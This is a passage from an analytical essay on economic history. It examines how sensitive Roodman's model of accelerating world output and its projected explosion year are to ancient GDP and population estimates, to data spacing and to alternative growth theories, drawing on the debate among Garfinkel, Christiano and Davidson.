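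No measurement supports the $400 assumed for 10,000 BCE. People could not have survived on much less than a subsistence income, but they could have had more. In *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (Book and Sword, 2015), an ancient historian objects to the claim that income per person did not grow before 1800 and says that quite a bit of historical evidence contradicts De Long's assumptions about the distant past.

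Maddison's world averages of $467 per person for 1 CE and $453 for 1000 CE rest on somewhat more evidence but are still partly guesswork. They also depend on how many people lived in each region, so mistakes in the population figures affect them. The two values differ by only 3 percent, far too little to show that the world became poorer over that millennium.

Better evidence starts later and covers few places. Estimates for France are strong from 1280 onward because the historian Leonardo Ridolfi analysed wages and prices in documents that include records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Research of this kind is the basis for the western European revisions that raise average world income in 1500 from $566 to $625. An extra $59 for each of the world's 438 million people comes to about $26 billion. Maddison put western Europe's population at about 57 million, so its average income had to rise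 by roughly $450 to produce that change.

The revision raises GWP in 1500 by about 10 percent, from $248 billion to $274 billion. It has a larger effect on growth, because Roodman leaves Maddison's figure for 1000 CE unchanged. Income per person now rises by 38 percent between 1000 and 1500 instead of 25 percent. If western Europe was also richer in 1000 than Maddison believed, some of that extra growth is an artefact of revising only the later date.

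The Maddison Project, the group at the University of Groningen that continues Maddison's work, has improved many country estimates but has not supplied new world totals for these early dates. Newberry added up the regions in its 2020 release and got a series in which income jumps around 1250 and then drifts down until about 1700. He attributes this to gaps between the regions that change over time, not to real changes in the world economy. Anyone who wants a world figure for 1000 CE must therefore still rely largely on Maddison's own estimates.

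### Radiocarbon dates as a check

An independent check on the population estimates would need evidence that McEvedy and Jones did not use. One candidate is radiocarbon dating, which archaeologists use to date charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people leave more remains, so if a region has many more dated finds from one millennium than from the one before, its population may have grown.

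Garfinkel gathered several datasets of this kind that he believed economists had not analysed before. The data often show a period of rapid growth within a region, which the archaeologists link to the start of intensive farming there. He thought this pattern fitted a few separate jumps in growth at least weakly better than one steady acceleration. But he later explained that he had mainly used these data to test whether growth was proportional to population, a scale effect of 1. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so evidence against a scale effect of 1 does not necessarily count against his estimate.

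Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on Garfinkel's work, distrusted the method because people who take up farming also change how they live and what they make. The number of remains per person may therefore change just when researchers want to compare populations. He also pointed out that the supposed turning point was a different event in each dataset. Garfinkel conceded that he did not know whether archaeologists had identified the start of intensive farming independently or had picked the moment when the growth began.

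Remains also decay over time, so fewer survive from earlier periods, and an uncorrected count would make a population of constant size look as if it had grown. Because finds are plentiful in some regions and scarce in others, Newberry considers the archaeological record too patchy for estimates of world population over many millennia.

Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for telling the two patterns of growth apart. He thought the other datasets he had examined, including McEvedy and Jones's, were probably useless for this. Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But this evidence is about when growth sped up in particular places, so it cannot settle whether the world had 170 million or 300 million people in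 1 CE.

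## Refitting the curve with different data

Roodman fitted his equation to several versions of the series to see how much the result depends on the data. He changed the starting date, the number of observations after 1950, and the early figures, and he tried De Long's estimates.

| Data | *B* | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 plus 2019 (preferred fit) | 0.552 | 2047 |
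| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.429 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 plus 2019 | 0.630 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, early GWP scaled down | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early GWP scaled up | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

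The scale effect *B* is above zero, the value for exponential growth, in all eight fits. The lowest estimate, 0.429, is about ten standard errors above zero. The explosion year is much less stable and ranges over half a century.

Starting the data a million years ago brings the date forward by 6 or 13 years, but Roodman trusts those fits less. Under the equation fitted with annual data after 1950, humanity had a 98 percent chance of never taking off from its position in 1 million BCE. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the equation leaves out something important about them. Under the preferred fit, a takeoff from humanity's position in 10,000 BCE is almost certain, with a median date of 1527.

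### Data since 1950

Using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 delays the median explosion year by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, while rescaling the ancient figures moves it by only three or four years.

If the equation were right, this choice should make little difference, because the calculation already allows for the spacing of the observations. Roodman suspects that it matters because of economic cycles. When output rises above its trend, it may grow more slowly for a few years until it returns to trend. His equation has no such trend, so in annual data it can look as if growth slows because the economy has become larger, and that lowers *B*. He therefore "mildly" prefers the ten-yearly data.

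The size of the random shocks may be another reason *B* is lower in the fit to annual data. In Roodman's model, *B* also determines how quickly the shocks grow as the economy grows. His estimates imply that, at the 2019 level of output, shocks would typically push annual growth up or down by about 10 percentage points in the preferred fit and a little under 5 points in the fit to annual data. Actual growth between 1950 and 2019 stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent a year. Annual observations show this steadiness more fully than observations ten years apart, and a lower *B* fits it better.

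The most recent observations also have a large effect. With data ending in 2000, the median explosion year, when predicted output becomes infinite, is 2031. Adding observations for 2010 and 2019 moves it to 2047. The predicted explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. Using De Long's series puts the explosion in 2022.

### Errors in the ancient figures

Roodman's weights, 1 ÷ (1 + 2*h*²), already reduce the influence of dates with a large HYDE error range, *h*. The 1 stands for the variation in history itself, and 2*h*² stands for measurement error. The error counts twice because growth between two dates depends on two estimates, and both may be wrong.

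To test the early figures more directly, Roodman multiplied each GWP value by *e*^−*h* and refitted the curve, then did the same with *e*^*h* (*e* is about 2.718). The first change reduces GWP in 10,000 BCE to 37 percent of the original estimate and GWP in 1 CE to 47 percent, but leaves 2019 almost unchanged. The second multiplies the two early values by 2.7 and 2.1.

These are large changes, yet *B* moves by only about 11 percent. Output rises about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and scaling the early values down increases that rise by only 9 percent on a logarithmic scale. Because output rises slightly more, growth can reach its modern rate with a slightly smaller *B*.

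The test is seriously limited because it moves all the early values in the same direction. An error at a single date can distort the pattern of acceleration more, and 1 CE is the obvious date to check. The table shows average growth in Roodman's series and what it would be if GWP in 1 CE had been $140 billion instead of $78.4 billion.

| Period | Growth in the series (% a year) | Growth with $140 billion in 1 CE (% a year) |
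|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In the series, growth roughly doubles after 1 CE. The increase disappears if GWP in that year was about $140 billion, 1.8 times the estimate. That figure is realistic, because at the series' income of $467 per person it implies a population of 300 million, close to the average of the five other estimates for 1 CE that McEvedy and Jones quoted. Roodman's upward rescaling more than doubles GWP in 1 CE, but it also raises the figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500, so growth still speeds up, from 0.036 to 0.054 percent a year.

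*B* would stay above zero even with a higher figure for 1 CE, because most of the acceleration comes later. In a rough calculation from the averages in the table, the growth rate rises about 12-fold and typical output about 44-fold from 1500–1820 to 1950–2019, which implies a *B* of about 0.7. The same calculation for the two periods before 1500 gives about 0.3, or zero with the higher figure for 1 CE. The data from 1500 onward would therefore still show superexponential growth on their own, but they provide only five centuries of evidence for it.

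Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes a simpler forecast from Roodman's data. By his count, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took thousands of years and the second a few hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts growth at 30 percent within a few decades. In the published series, however, growth already averages 0.31 percent a year in the eleventh century and does not pass 3 percent until after 1950. The tenfold increases then take about 6,000 and 950 years. If the next interval shrinks in the same proportion, it lasts about 150 years, and growth reaches 30 percent around 2100. Even the eleventh-century figure depends heavily on interpolation, which raises income per person by 13 percent that century because population was growing.

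### Fits to population and income

Kremer's estimates of *B* for population are about twice Roodman's. Kremer found 1.03 in one fit and 1.22 in another that stopped in 1960, just before births began to fall worldwide. Roodman found 0.56, with a median explosion year of 2175. The two economists used different methods and different samples.

Kremer compared the average growth rate between two dates with the population at the earlier date, and treated what his equation did not explain as random error. Roodman objects that a shock in one decade, such as a plague, changes the population and therefore growth in later decades, and that Kremer's method does not account for how these effects accumulate over a long gap between observations. Roodman's model includes shocks at every moment and accounts for their accumulation.

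Kremer's data begin in 1 million BCE, while Roodman's population fit begins in 10,000 BCE and continues to 2019, well into the fall in birth rates. In the GWP fits with ten-yearly data, the earlier start raises *B* by only 0.08. Stopping in 1960 probably accounts for much of the difference of about 0.2 between Kremer's own two figures. Together, these sample differences are too small to explain a gap of half a point or more, so the method probably matters as well. Separating the effects of sample and method would require fitting Roodman's population data with Kremer's method, and Roodman's tables contain no such fit.

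Regressions like Kremer's do not always produce a value of *B* near 1. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported a similar regression on population from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval for *B* ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so these data could not rule out exponential growth. When he added later observations, *B* became significantly greater than zero only once the data extended to about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, *B* was above zero for most end dates, but this depended on a single observation, growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Garfinkel assumed normally distributed errors, so his regressions have the weakness Roodman sees in Kremer's.

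*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) also finds a *B* of 1. It fits population directly to the calendar date, with 2030 as the year of infinity, using a formula modified so that population stays finite. It cites an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who assumed that infinity would come in 2030, 2040 or 2050 and found best-fitting values of *B* of about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88 respectively. The data alone give little basis for choosing between these pairs of date and *B*, so such fits determine *B* only loosely.

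Roodman's equation works less well for income per person. *B* is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which he uses as a stand-in for the most advanced economies. When started from incomes in 10,000 BCE, both fits put the median explosion date before 6600 BCE. Income stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose abruptly, which is hard to reproduce with one smooth curve.

### One accelerating curve or several changes

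The same problem affects GWP to a lesser degree. Hanson's alternative, a sum of exponentials, allows for abrupt changes. If one savings account starts with $1,000 and doubles every century, and another starts with $1 and doubles every decade, their total grows at close to the slower rate for a long time. The second account overtakes the first after about 110 years, and from then on the total doubles about every ten years. Hanson fitted two million years of world output this way, with separate terms for the growth that came with toolmaking, farming and industry.

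Roodman objects that Hanson's model, taken literally, means the seeds of the industrial economy existed two million years ago and took that long to become visible. The model also does not explain why new kinds of growth appear. And it is unlikely to reassure anyone who finds Roodman's 2047 date absurd, because Hanson used the pattern of past changes to project another growth phase in which output would double within days or weeks.

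Garfinkel favours the explanation that growth rose because of a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, when a constraint on growth, such as dependence on plants and animals for energy, was lifted over a few centuries. He points out that modern growth began in Britain and its neighbours although China had far more people, which is odd if population size was the main cause. He also notes that the regression will give a *B* above zero, implying a scale effect, for any series with a large, lasting increase in growth, even if growth is zero until 1700 and a steady 2 percent afterwards. A positive *B* for the whole of history therefore cannot show that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

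Christiano, replying in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, agreed that the figure for 1 CE was too uncertain to show acceleration before 1500, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence. He argued for a continuous curve partly because three exponentials have many more adjustable parameters, so they should fit much better before anyone prefers them. He also argued that growth kept rising between 1500 and the twentieth century, the period with the best data, and that three exponentials fit that period "terribly". He added that if historians' estimates are too weak to support steady acceleration, their sense that there were two distinct revolutions also deserves little trust.

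Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like two exponentials added together. World growth during it would depend on how quickly new methods spread between countries. He also thought the evidence for the period after 1500 was weaker than Christiano believed. Population figures for most countries were still rough guesses, and part of the increase came from a single event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia.

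This reply weakens Christiano's argument about the recent data, because both he and Garfinkel expect gradual acceleration after 1500. It also makes Garfinkel's hypothesis harder to test, because a transition with no particular shape could fit almost any series. Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies without fully explaining why they all changed at about the same time. He replied that we can see that they changed together without knowing why.

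Roodman's main complaint was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, which is what Garfinkel meant by hyperbolic growth. Roodman thought the important question was whether *B* is above 0, since any positive value leads to infinity if the curve continues. Garfinkel accepted this, but said that with perfectly accurate data he would still reject the idea of a long-standing trend if *B* for 5000 BCE to 1700 came out significantly below 0.5. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past.

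Output can also grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate doubles at regular intervals. Rejecting *B* = 0 does not rule this out, because the test compares only two kinds of curve. Roodman's figures count against it, because the growth rate took thousands of years to double in ancient times but only about a century around 1800, and doubly exponential growth requires those intervals to be equal. But the long ancient interval depends on the same doubtful estimate for 1 CE.

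### Where the preferred fit goes wrong

Roodman also checked how well his model would have predicted each observation from earlier data alone. For instance, he fitted it to the series up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had data from the beginning of the industrial boom. If the model were correct, the chance of three given consecutive observations all being above the 90th percentile would be about one in a thousand.

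Since 1960 the errors have gone the other way, and the four observations from 1990 onward are all lower than the model predicts. A statistical test confirms that successive errors tend to be in the same direction in all four main fits, including the preferred one. This pattern looks more like a change in how growth works than chance, although it does not show what changed.

Davidson's explanation is that for most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke this feedback loop. He thinks advanced AI could restore it by doing the work of additional people. The world figures fit his timing only loosely, since growth in total output kept rising until after 1950. Birth rates fell later in poorer countries, and catch-up growth there also raised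 the total.

Values since 2019 have also been low. World output fell in 2020, during the pandemic, and recovered in 2021, and growth since 2019 has averaged roughly 3 percent a year on IMF figures. Extending the series at that rate gives a GWP of about $88 trillion in 2025. The median path of the preferred fit, calculated from Roodman's estimates, reaches about $113 trillion that year, which would have required average growth of 7.4 percent a year. The fit to annual data is closer, at about $97 trillion.

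The shortfall alone is not enough to reject the preferred fit. In the model, output had a little less than a one in five chance of being that low. But the chance is that high only because the model's shocks are much larger than the ones the modern economy has experienced. Restarting the preferred fit from $88 trillion in 2025, without estimating *B* again, moves the median explosion year from 2047 to about 2050.
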